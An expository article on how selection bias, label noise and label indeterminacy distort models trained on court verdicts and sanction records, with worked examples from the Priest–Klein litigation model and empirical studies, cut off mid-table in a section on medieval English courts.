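# Selection bias and label noise in training data from courts, moderators and sanction records

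## How conduct becomes a labelled record

Every lasting group sorts conduct into what it allows and what it punishes. Friends do this with cold looks, web forums with moderators who delete posts, and states with courts and agencies. The sorting that a group shares and acts on is its *community classification*, and the body or practice whose verdicts members treat as settling the matter is its *classification institution*. Researchers have tried to predict court verdicts with statistics since the 1960s. Today they mostly use machine learning models that take a description of an act and return the probability that the community would class it as punishable.

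To learn to tell whether conduct breaks a rule, a model needs examples with answers, and past official decisions are the obvious source. Each stored decision (a judgment, a deleted post, a tax audit) is a *record*, and its answer, usually "violation" or "no violation", is its *label*. But officials rule on only a small and unusual part of what people do, and two officials may rule differently on the same facts, so a model can match the records very well and still misjudge ordinary conduct.

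Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2026 that AI agents will have to make such predictions constantly. An agent that chooses suppliers for a retailer will face choices nobody foresaw, such as whether to drop a supplier because a local politician asks for it. No set of instructions, laws or norms covers every case. People cope by predicting how their community's institutions would classify a choice and how likely somebody is to punish it. The three want agents to do the same, partly because a society's rules hold only as long as most participants follow them voluntarily.

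Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that provoked them, and adjust later conduct. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a simulated world where a newcomer runs errands among other agents under an unstated rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary, such as one door being off limits or the queue having to zigzag, so that a model cannot rely on what it remembers from training. Whenever an agent breaks the rule, a red X visible to everyone immediately marks that agent. After 200 steps, the best of the language models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished its errands without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. The models learned something from being sanctioned themselves but little from watching others be sanctioned. Official records consist entirely of sanctions on others, though a model usually encounters them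 in training rather than while it is acting.

In the simulated world, the sanction equals one minus permissibility, so every violation draws a sanction and nothing else does. Human sanctions are vaguer. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people often punish by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without indicating which rule was broken. In their experiment, agents in a debate withheld their reasoning from a newcomer that broke a hidden rule of style. Models that picked up the rule tended to copy the group's harmless quirks too. Outside the laboratory, most violations also draw no sanction that anybody records.

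### From an act to a court file

Before an official can decide anything, somebody has to notice the act, mind it and do something about it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gave these steps names that are still in use. *Naming* is recognising an experience as an injury. *Blaming* is holding somebody else at fault, which turns the injury into a grievance. *Claiming* is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, wholly or in part, there is a dispute. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for a long time took it for granted that ten years of the job would leave them short of breath. They could not blame an employer or a manufacturer, let alone sue one, until they came to see breathlessness as a disease.

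Felstiner and colleagues hold that most of the attrition happens early, and losses at that stage leave no trace. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) observed in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that even a survey cannot detect an injury the victim never perceives. Outside evidence occasionally shows how many injuries are missed. If medical knowledge implies that 30% of a population near a radiation source should develop cancer, and only 10% know they are ill, the difference is the share with unnamed injuries. No such baseline exists for most norms.

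Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured the steps from grievance to court filing. In January 1980 interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts and asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years. They screened out most matters worth less than $1,000. About 42% of households had at least one grievance. Miller and Sarat drew the results as a pyramid, with grievances at the base and court filings at the tip.

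| Out of 1,000 grievances | All kinds | Torts (injury or damage) | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer involved | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

One grievance in twenty reached a court, but the rate varied widely by type of grievance. Nearly half of post-divorce grievances got there, because changing alimony or visiting rights often requires a court. Insurers routinely settle most tort claims. Seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never made a claim. Miller and Sarat suggest that looking for another job or flat may be easier, that people who complain risk being seen as troublemakers, and that many were unsure of their legal rights. A post-divorce grievance was about 56 times as likely as a discrimination grievance to end in a court file. A model trained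 on those files would get many examples of alimony disputes and very few of discrimination, for reasons largely unrelated to how often either wrong occurs.

The steepest fall in this table is from 449 disputes to 50 court filings, but most attrition could still happen earlier. Interviewers could count a grievance only after a household had named an injury and blamed someone for it, and they left out small matters, which people are presumably most likely to let go. The base of the pyramid consists of grievances rather than violations, because nobody checked how many of the complaints a court would have upheld. The data are also old, and the five districts were not a random sample of the country, so the pyramid's general shape is more reliable than its exact rates.

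Crimes also enter police records unevenly. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), based on a national survey of victims, found that Americans reported almost half of violent victimizations to the police. They reported 73% of robberies and 69% of aggravated assaults, but only 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

More cases drop out after they reach officials. Parties settle, prosecutors drop charges, and courts publish only some of their decisions. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme result in China, where the public case collections used for judgment prediction contain only guilty verdicts. Legal language models trained on these collections attach a criminal charge to any case they receive, including an injury in self-defence and an act by someone below the age of criminal responsibility. To obtain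 innocent cases, the researchers had a language model rewrite half of the existing ones, for example by reducing an illegal logger's haul to 3 cubic metres when the offence requires 10. Five legal annotators checked samples of the output. On the new test, even the best existing legal models scored below 0.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

Invented innocent cases are a stopgap. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that models may come to rely on artificial cues of innocence. It also notes that prediction models usually take their facts from the written judgment, which often leans towards guilt. A judge who has decided to convict naturally sets out the facts that support a conviction. Someone who asks a model about an act before doing it has no such write-up to give it, so the filters affect how acts are described as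 well as which acts appear in the data.

Selection can also make a predictor look better than it is. The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and according to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a person who always predicted "reverse" would be right 63% of the time. That figure would be a poor estimate of how often lower courts go wrong, because it reflects which cases the justices agree to hear.

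### Missing, wrong and unknowable labels

Suppose tenants sue landlords over unreturned deposits, and many of the suits settle. If a researcher leaves the settled suits out of a dataset, the tried suits that remain may not resemble them. The likely result is *selection bias*, which is error caused by systematic differences between the recorded cases and the conduct the predictor will be applied to. Now suppose a judge in one of the tried suits overlooks a receipt and rules the wrong way. This is *label noise*, a disagreement between the recorded label and the label the institution would give on full and consistent consideration. If the researcher instead keeps the settled suits, each needs a label, but no court ruled on them and nobody can now find out how one would have ruled. This problem is called *label indeterminacy*.

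*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) uses settlements to distinguish selection bias from label indeterminacy. It also distinguishes both from legal indeterminacy, the long-standing debate among legal theorists over whether the law yields a single right answer. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) gives another example, in which a jailed defendant will appear for trial regardless of what he would have done if released.

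The term "label indeterminacy" comes from medicine. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest. In 1,650 cases, the doctors later withdrew life-sustaining treatment and the patient died, so nobody can know whether that patient would have recovered. Annotators or further evidence can supply a label that is merely missing, but these labels are unknowable, and a modeller has no principled way to choose among several plausible candidates. The researchers tried ten ways of handling the unknown labels, and the resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. Yet for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method gave no chance of recovery while another gave more than 10%. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this disagreement because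 it can only use patients with known outcomes.

Distinguishing selection bias from label noise is useful in practice because they have different remedies. A second panel can rehear a sample of decided cases to measure label noise. To measure selection, investigators can collect examples of conduct that never reached an official. A panel could also give its opinion on a settled suit, but that would be another guess at what the original court would have done.

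### What a model estimates and what its builder wants

Some notation makes the gap exact. Let X be the facts about an act that the predictor receives. Let Y be the true classification, which is 1 if the institution would find a violation on full and consistent consideration and 0 if it would not. Y* is the label in the record, and S is 1 if the act entered the record and 0 otherwise. (Whether an official verdict can be wrong about a norm at all is a question in its own right; the notation assumes that it can.) A model that learns from records estimates

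P(Y* = 1 | X, S = 1),

the probability of a "violation" label among recorded acts with those facts. Its builder wants

P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of a violation among all acts with those facts. Between them lies P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the true rate of violations among the recorded acts. The distance from the model's estimate to this middle quantity is due to label noise, and the distance from the middle quantity to the builder's target is due to selection. The errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a plausible overall rate of violations is weak evidence that either one is small.

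Selection is not always harmful. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) builds on a scheme that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. Selection is *ignorable* if, among acts with the same X, entry into the record does not depend on Y. Then P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | X), and recorded acts are a fair guide to unrecorded acts with the same facts. For example, if a forum's moderators review one in ten posts by new members and one in a hundred by old ones, picking at random within each group, their records over-represent newcomers tenfold, but the selection is still ignorable as long as X includes length of membership.

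Selection is non-ignorable when entry still depends on the label after conditioning on X. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) gives the equivalent definition for classifiers. The usual cause is a factor outside X that affects both entry and the label. Boeken and colleagues use the example of a bank that relies partly on an expert's advice when it issues loans. The bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. If the expert's advice is good, the borrowers who get loans are safer than one would predict from their digital files, and a model that uses only those files will underestimate default among applicants in general. The Chinese verdicts are the limiting case because entry depends on the verdict itself, so P(Y* = 1 | X, S = 1) is 1 whatever the facts.

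There is a repair for the bank if it has kept the expert's advice, Z, and if Z accounts for the remaining link between selection and default. It estimates the default rate for each combination of X and Z among the loans it granted, then averages over how often each value of Z occurs among all applicants with that X:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X, Z = z, S = 1) · P(Z = z | X), summed over the values z.

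Z is required only during training. A bank can meet this requirement because it has files on the applicants it turned away. A court would need the equivalent of Z for conduct that never came before it, and it will seldom have that.

Nobody can check from the records alone whether selection is ignorable, because Y is missing exactly when S = 0. Even if selection is ignorable, the equality holds only for facts that occur in the record, and the model has to extrapolate to any others. The model must also be flexible enough to fit the true pattern. A simpler model will fit best where records are dense, so the mix of cases will still affect it.

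### A thousand acts

An example with fictitious numbers shows how much records can differ from conduct. Of 1,000 acts, 150 are clear violations, 100 are borderline and 750 are clearly fine. Half of the borderline acts are violations. Officials record 10% of the clear violations, 60% of the borderline acts and 2% of the clearly fine ones.

| Group | Acts | Violations | Share recorded | Records | Violations in the record |
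|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 150 | 150 | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| Borderline | 100 | 50 | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| Clearly fine | 750 | 0 | 2% | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 9% | 90 | 45 |

The record holds 90 cases, half of them violations. The *base rate*, the share of all conduct that is a violation, is 20%. Borderline acts make up a tenth of all conduct but two thirds of the record. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's model predicts a tilt towards close cases in lawsuits, because parties who can foresee the verdict tend to settle.

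How much this distorts the model's predictions depends on X. If the facts are rich enough to place an act in its group, and officials pick at random within each group, selection is ignorable. The model learns the correct probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and when applied to all 1,000 acts, it correctly predicts 200 violations. If the facts are too thin to tell the groups apart, a model trained on the same 90 records gives every act a 50% chance of being a violation, two and a half times the true rate. Calling a body of records ignorably selected therefore makes little sense without saying which facts go with it.

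A dataset builder who knows the recording rates can reweight the records. Each recorded clear violation then counts as 10 acts, each borderline case as 1.67 and each clearly fine act as 50, which restores the original total of 1,000 acts and the base rate of 20%. But only someone with independent information about unrecorded conduct can know the rates. Reweighting also magnifies label errors, because 15 records now represent three quarters of all the acts, and wrongly labelling one of them as a violation would add 50 false violations to the weighted data.

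Testing a model on held-out records also gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy on conduct at large. If 100 of 1,000 acts are borderline, but 60 of the 90 recorded cases are, a model that is always right about clear acts and guesses at random on borderline ones will be right about 67% of the time on the record and 95% of the time on all acts. A model that always answers "violation" will score 50% on the record and 20% on all acts if those are the shares of violations in each. Label noise is also higher in the record if officials err mostly on close cases. If they mislabel a fifth of borderline acts and no others, they would make 20 errors in ruling on all 1,000 acts (2%), but the record would contain 12 errors in 90 cases (13%).

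The analysis so far assumes that officials pick at random among borderline acts. If victims of real violations complain harder, officials might instead record 48 of the 50 borderline violations and 12 of the 50 borderline acts that are allowed. Of the 60 borderline records, 80% would then be violations, so a model would learn that a borderline act has a 0.8 probability of being a violation, when the true probability is 0.5. Reweighting by the group's recording rate leaves that error in place and puts the base rate at 23%. The same records could come from another community where 80 of the 100 borderline acts are violations and officials record 60% of all borderline acts at random, which would also produce 48 violations and 12 permitted acts. A larger sample of the same kind would not distinguish the two communities. That would require getting the institution to rule on borderline acts that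 never entered the record.

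## Lawsuits that reach trial: the Priest–Klein model

The thousand-act example assumed its recording rates. For civil lawsuits, economists have tried to derive such rates from what each side knows about the case and what a trial would cost. In the best-known attempt, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) asked which disputes go to trial when both sides could save money by settling. Only those disputes can supply a label, because a settlement leaves no verdict.

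### Disputes as points on a line

The model places every dispute on a line. A dispute's position, y, measures how far the defendant's conduct went in the direction the law forbids. If y is above the *decision standard*, y\*, the court finds a violation and the plaintiff wins. Otherwise, the plaintiff loses. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) uses the example of a road accident, where y is the speed of the defendant's car and y\* is a limit of 30 miles per hour. The court never makes a mistake in this model, so there is no label noise.

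The parties do make mistakes. The driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the injured person saw the car coming, and both have heard the witnesses. The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d, where the errors ε_p and ε_d are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Both sides know y\* and σ. Each turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff would win:

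P_p = Φ((y_p − y\*)/σ) and P_d = Φ((y_d − y\*)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. P_d is the defendant's view of the plaintiff's chances, so a confident defendant has a low P_d.

The rest is money. Let J be the damages at stake, C_p and C_d the two sides' costs of a trial, and S_p and S_d their costs of settling. (S stands for settlement costs throughout this section, and no longer for entry into the record.) The plaintiff will accept no less than P_p·J − C_p + S_p, and the defendant will pay no more than P_d·J + C_d − S_d. If the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, no settlement can suit both and the case goes to trial. Writing C for C_p + C_d and S for S_p + S_d, the condition for a trial becomes

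P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J.

The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is about the claim than the defendant. The right side, K, is the joint saving from settling as a share of the damages, J. If J is $90,000, a trial costs each side $20,000 and a settlement costs each side $5,000, then K is 30,000/90,000, or 1/3. Priest and Klein used the same value in their simulations.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) works through two cases that show why position on the line matters. To put them in terms of the road accident, let σ be 5 mph. In the first case, the plaintiff estimates 30 mph, exactly the standard. Half of the bell curve around that estimate lies above the standard, so P_p is 50%. The defendant estimates 25 mph, one standard deviation lower, so P_d is 16%. The gap is 34 points, just over K. With the sums above, the plaintiff wants at least $30,000 and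 the defendant will pay at most about $29,300, so they go to trial.

If both estimates move two standard deviations further from the standard, to 20 and 15 mph, the parties still disagree by 5 mph, but P_p is about 2% and P_d about 0.1%. The gap of about 2 points is far below K, so they settle. They also settle when the speed is far above the limit. If the car was going 50 mph, one side may estimate 45 and the other 55, but both expect the driver to lose.

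How often the errors produce a large enough gap depends on the true speed. At exactly 30 mph, P_p and P_d are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that P_p exceeds P_d by more than K is (1 − K)²/2. With K at 1/3, that is 2/9, or 22%. Numerical integration gives 15% for a true speed of 25 or 35 mph, 4% for 20 or 40, and 0.5% for 15 or 45. Close cases are therefore the most likely to reach trial, although nearly four in five settle even when the true speed is exactly at the standard. In half of all disputes at the standard, the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chances lower than the defendant does, so the two sides have no reason to go to trial.

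### The five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee distinguish five claims in the 1984 article, which have fared very differently.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Standing within the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Proved for equal stakes |
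| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True for very accurate estimates, otherwise only sometimes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Proved in the limit |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the legal standard or the judges | False under many plausible assumptions |

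Priest and Klein argued from graphs and simulations in 1984. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, prove the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses. They assume that disputes are spread continuously along the line, with some at every point and no infinitely dense spot. They also keep the 1984 assumption that the parties settle whenever some amount would suit both. The proofs hold whether or not the parties consider how common each kind of dispute is when they estimate their chances.

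The limit result comes from a change of units. Let z = (y − y\*)/σ be a dispute's distance from the standard in standard deviations, Π(z) the probability of a trial at that distance, and g(y) the density of disputes at y. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial, W, is the number of trials above the standard divided by the number of all trials:

W = ∫₀^∞ Π(z)·g(σz + y\*) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z)·g(σz + y\*) dz.

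As σ shrinks towards zero, σz + y\* approaches y\* for every z. The density g then has practically the same value wherever trials occur, so it cancels, leaving the area under Π to the right of zero divided by the whole area. With equal stakes, Π is symmetric around zero and the ratio is one half. Very accurate parties go to trial only over disputes extremely close to the standard, and there are about as many of those just above it as just below.

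The next table uses the formula to show how accurate the parties have to be. It assumes that disputes follow a normal distribution with its mean one standard deviation below y\*, and that K is 1/3. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16% of them.

| Parties' error σ, relative to the spread of disputes | Share of disputes that reach trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
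| 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 48% |

Each of these win rates is closer to 50% than 16% is, as the bias hypothesis requires. Lee and Klerman prove that this will happen at any level of accuracy if the distribution of disputes is symmetric and log-concave (a class of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve) and the parties ignore that distribution when judging their chances. But the win rate gets very close to 50% only when fewer than 1% of disputes go to trial. Priest and Klein believed that American courts met this condition, because only about 1% of cases ended in a trial and they assumed the other 99% settled. In fact, judges dismiss many cases or decide them on a motion. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and note that elsewhere it is often 20% or lower.

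Unequal stakes affect which cases reach trial. A surgeon who loses a malpractice trial pays the damages and also loses reputation, which the patient does not gain. To account for this, the formal model multiplies P_p by α, the plaintiff's stake as a fraction of the defendant's, so that a trial requires αP_p − P_d > K. With α at 0.5 and K at 1/3, even a patient certain of winning gets a trial only if the surgeon puts the risk of losing below one in six. Surgeons therefore settle the cases they would probably lose and win most of those that go to trial. In patent suits the plaintiff often has the larger stake, because a judgment that the patent is invalid would also free every other alleged infringer.

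### When one side knows more

In the 1984 model, the two sides are equally well informed. Around the same time, other economists built models in which one side knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning and the other knows only the distribution of such chances. In a *screening* model, the less-informed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The better-informed side accepts if its case is weak and otherwise goes to trial.

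*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) uses a simple model of this kind to argue against the fifty-percent prediction. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2016) sets out a version with two types of claim. For example, suppose half of the claims are weak and would win 20% of the time at trial, while the other half are strong and would win 80% of the time. The damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling is free.

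Suppose that only the defendant knows which type the claim is. If the plaintiff demands $90,000, a defendant who faces a strong claim will pay, since a trial would cost just as much on average ($80,000 in damages plus $10,000 in costs). A defendant who faces a weak claim expects a trial to cost $30,000 and refuses. The plaintiff then gets $90,000 half the time and an average of $10,000 after costs the other half, or $50,000 overall. Every defendant would accept a demand of $30,000, but the plaintiff does better on average by demanding $90,000. All the strong claims therefore settle and all the weak ones go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of trials, although they would have won half if every dispute had been tried.

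If the plaintiff has the knowledge instead and the defendant makes the offer, the result reverses, even though the disputes, the law and the court are the same. The defendant's best offer is $10,000. Plaintiffs with weak claims accept it, those with strong claims refuse, and plaintiffs win 80% of trials. The rates need not be 20% and 80%. Weak claims could win at almost any rate, provided that strong claims are enough stronger to make the high demand worthwhile. Shavell shows that any win rate at trial is possible, whatever the win rate would have been among the settled cases had they gone to trial.

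In *signalling* models, the informed side makes the offer. A defendant with a bad case wants to pass for one with a good case by offering little. To make bluffing unprofitable, the plaintiff has to reject some low offers, and reject lower offers more often. In the version that Gelbach discusses, a defendant who would lose with probability q goes to trial with probability 1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K). If K is 1/3, defendants with an 80% chance of losing go to trial 45% of the time, and those with a 20% chance go 91% of the time. The probability of trial rises gradually with the strength of the defendant's case, whereas in the screening model it jumps at a cutoff. In both models, the informed side's strongest cases are the most likely to produce a verdict, including cases that are not close.

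Both kinds of model overstate how unevenly information is divided between the two sides. In Klerman and colleagues' example, an employee who sues for discrimination knows more about how the supervisor behaved, the employer knows more about how the employee's work compared with that of others, and each can find out some of what the other knows. Their own models therefore return to the 1984 set-up, with two noisy estimates of the same facts, and add explicit bargaining. In most versions, close cases are again the most likely to reach trial, but the win rate depends on who makes the offer. A plaintiff who can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand settles nearly all the cases it would probably lose and wins well over half of those it takes to trial. If the two sides instead submit sealed figures and settle at the midpoint whenever the defendant's offer is at least as high as the plaintiff's demand,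 plaintiffs can win 50% of trials, but this requires equal costs, equally aggressive bargaining and some further assumptions.

The plaintiff win rate at trial need not approach 50% even as the parties' predictions become almost perfectly accurate. Gelbach shows this with a counterexample that keeps the 1984 rule for when a trial happens. In a simple form of it, both sides nearly always agree on who would win, and they settle. In a small fraction of disputes, each side is certain it will win, and only these go to trial. In an equally small fraction, both sides expect to lose, and they settle too. The set-up doesn't fix how often plaintiffs are right in the disputes that go to trial. If they are right one time in ten, they win 10% of trials, even as the fraction of mistaken parties shrinks towards zero. If plaintiffs would have won 40% of all disputes, selection has lowered the win rate from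 40% to 10%, further from 50%.

This example does not contradict the limit theorem, because the theorem assumes that each side's error is independent of y. That assumption might hold when the parties misjudge how fast a car was going, but it probably fails when they share a mistaken theory of the law, since the theory would bias their estimates in the same direction in every case it applied to.

The trial selection hypothesis holds up well because it requires only that the decision to settle be related to the merits, as it is in nearly all models where people bargain over an expected verdict. Klerman and Lee know of just one model without a selection effect. The fifty-percent prediction also requires trials to be as likely just above the standard as at the same distance below it, and to be concentrated where disputes are about equally common on both sides. An advantage in knowledge or stakes,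 or the right to make the final offer, upsets this balance. Most of the evidence, which the next section examines, also favors the selection hypothesis over the fifty-percent prediction.

### A classifier that receives all the facts

Suppose someone trains a classifier on verdicts in road-accident cases to predict how a court would rule on any such dispute, including those that settle. The next table applies the 1984 model to 10,000 invented disputes at six speeds. As before, the limit is 30 mph, σ is 5 mph and K is 1/3.

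| True speed (mph) | Disputes | Share that reach trial | Trials | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 3,000 | 1.6% | 48 | Not liable |
| 22.5 | 3,000 | 9.2% | 276 | Not liable |
| 27.5 | 2,000 | 20.2% | 404 | Not liable |
| 32.5 | 1,000 | 20.2% | 202 | Liable |
| 37.5 | 500 | 9.2% | 46 | Liable |
| 42.5 | 500 | 1.6% | 8 | Liable |
| Total | 10,000 | 9.8% | 984 | |

Drivers are liable in 20% of the disputes and in 26% of the trials. This difference does not bias a classifier that receives the true speed. Drivers won every trial at 27.5 mph or less and lost every trial at 32.5 mph or more, and the settled disputes at those speeds would have ended the same way if tried. Selection is ignorable because it depends on the speed and on errors that have no bearing on the verdict. The classifier learns that the standard lies between 27.5 and 32.5 mph, and it correctly finds 2,000 liable drivers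 among the 10,000.

Selection even helps locate the standard here, because trials cluster where the verdict changes. The two middle speeds account for 30% of disputes but 62% of trials. If speeds are spread evenly within each 5 mph band, 100 trials would narrow the standard to an interval of about 0.4 mph on average, compared with about 0.75 mph for 100 disputes picked at random. Someone who wanted to locate the standard with few decisions, and could choose which disputes were decided, would also pick close ones.

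That benefit depends on close cases turning up on both sides of the standard. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models a lower court as a classifier that learns from a higher court's rulings, and examines what a litigant could achieve by choosing which cases the higher court hears. The learning methods it studies include the nearest-neighbour rule, which decides each new case like the most similar old one, and the support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, so that only the cases nearest to it matter. With either method, a campaigner can move the learned rule even if every verdict is correct. If the only precedents are a driver cleared at 29 mph and another held liable at 45, both methods put the standard at 37. A campaigner can even benefit from bringing a case that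 is sure to lose, if the defeat establishes a rule that suits them elsewhere. In the Priest–Klein model, nobody chooses cases to influence the rule, and the probability of trial is the same on both sides of the standard, so such gaps tend to close as trials accumulate.

### A classifier that receives less than the parties know

Real case files seldom contain the equivalent of the true speed. Suppose the file records only whether a bystander described the car as "fast". Bystanders say this in none of the disputes at 17.5 mph, 10% at 22.5, 30% at 27.5, 60% at 32.5, and all of them at the two highest speeds. The parties still bargain using their better evidence, so the same 984 disputes go to trial.

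| What the file records | Disputes | Drivers liable, all disputes | Trials | Drivers liable, trials only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | 2,500 | 64% | 324 | 54% |
| Not "fast" | 7,500 | 5% | 660 | 12% |

The classifier can only learn the last column. It will estimate a 12% chance of liability for a driver whose car nobody called fast, more than twice the true figure, and it will underestimate the chance for the other drivers by 10 percentage points. Both estimates are closer to 50% than the true figures are. A case that looks hopeless on file will usually settle if it really is hopeless. If it reaches trial, the parties probably knew something that made it closer than it looked, and the classifier learns the effect of that knowledge as if it were an effect of what is in the file.

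More trials of the same kind would only make the classifier's estimates of 54% and 12% more precise. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows more generally that a classifier's error on labelled cases may differ from its error on all cases, however large the sample, if selection depends on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome. The repair from the bank example would work only if somebody, perhaps an insurer, had recorded the speed in the settled disputes as well.

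Tests on held-out trials would not reveal the problem, because 54% and 12% are the correct figures for trials. As in the thousand-act example, such tests would also understate accuracy across all disputes. A classifier that predicts liability whenever the file records "fast" is right in 77% of the trials and in 87% of all the disputes.

The direction of the bias depends on how the parties bargain. In the screening example, a classifier that cannot tell weak claims from strong ones should give each a 50% chance of winning. It will instead learn 20% if defendants are the informed side and 80% if plaintiffs are. Moving every prediction away from 50% would reduce the error in the road-accident disputes but increase it in the screening example, and we cannot tell from the verdicts alone which correction is needed.

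Screening also leaves a gap that a fuller description cannot fill. If the file showed whether a claim was weak or strong, selection would be ignorable, but one type would still never go to trial, and the classifier would have no examples of it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem with decisions by experts. When every expert finds a case obvious, they may all handle it in the way that hides the outcome, and the paper warns that a model's predictions for such cases are extrapolation. In the Priest–Klein model, the missing cases are the extreme ones. Hardly any dispute over a car doing 60 mph in a 30 zone would reach a verdict. A classifier that receives the speed and assumes that faster is worse will get this case right anyway, but one that works from free text, with no such ordering built in, might not.

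The largest recent attempt to forecast ordinary lawsuits gives some idea of how much case files leave out. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) described 102,721 American civil filings by 98 features, including the text, the outcomes of similar earlier cases and the track records of the judge and the law firms. Their model predicted whether each case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement, and was right 61% of the time. They stress that its forecasts are not the parties' beliefs, because the parties have private information. Plaintiffs won 22% of the cases, lost 44% and settled 34%. Dropping the settlements, as most earlier studies did, would leave a dataset in which plaintiffs win a third of the time. Whether they would also have won a third of the settled cases depends on what the two sides knew when they settled.

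## Lawsuits that reach trial: what the tests found

To find out whether trials misrepresent disputes, a researcher has to know how the settled cases would have ended, and no court has ruled on those. Most tests of the Priest–Klein model look only at trials and check whether plaintiffs win half of them. According to Klerman and Lee, nearly all of these studies find that plaintiffs do not. This result is weak evidence against the model, because the model predicts 50% only if both sides have equal stakes and forecast verdicts very accurately. It also doesn't show whether plaintiffs would have done better or worse in the cases that settled. A handful of researchers had unusual records that let them get around this problem.

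### Evidence from settled cases

Malpractice insurers keep a file on every claim, however it ends. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review 1,452 closed files from five American insurers. The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and used a six-point scale to rate their confidence that a medical error had caused the patient's injury. A score of four or more counted as error. They judged whether there had been an error in 1,404 claims involving an injury.

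| How the claim ended | Error (889 claims) | No error (515 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a verdict | 614 (69%) | 134 (26%) |
| Neither payment nor verdict | 184 (21%) | 264 (51%) |
| Verdict | 91 (10%) | 117 (23%) |
| Share of verdicts that led to payment | 43% | 9% |

Claims without error were more than twice as likely to reach a verdict as claims with error. Many claims ended with neither a verdict nor a payment, and the gap is wider when these are excluded. Of the remaining claims, 47% of those without error went to a verdict, compared with 13% of those with error.

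The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, although the researchers told them to ignore it. Patients received money in 61% of the claims resolved out of court but won only 21% of the verdicts, so a reviewer swayed by the outcome would find too few errors among the tried claims. This may exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Second reviewers reread a tenth of the files and agreed only moderately with the first about whether an error had occurred. Their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 overall and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Leaving out the close calls raised it to 0.80 and barely changed the results.

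Medieval English courts allow a more direct comparison because, for a time, they also put settled cases to a jury. Victims in the thirteenth century often prosecuted crimes themselves, and many dropped the case in return for payment. From 1239, royal judges usually sent the accused to trial anyway. They could do this without the prosecutor because the jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, studied cases from 1239 to 1263, when many defendants had presumably settled believing it would protect them.

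| | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped without a settlement | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
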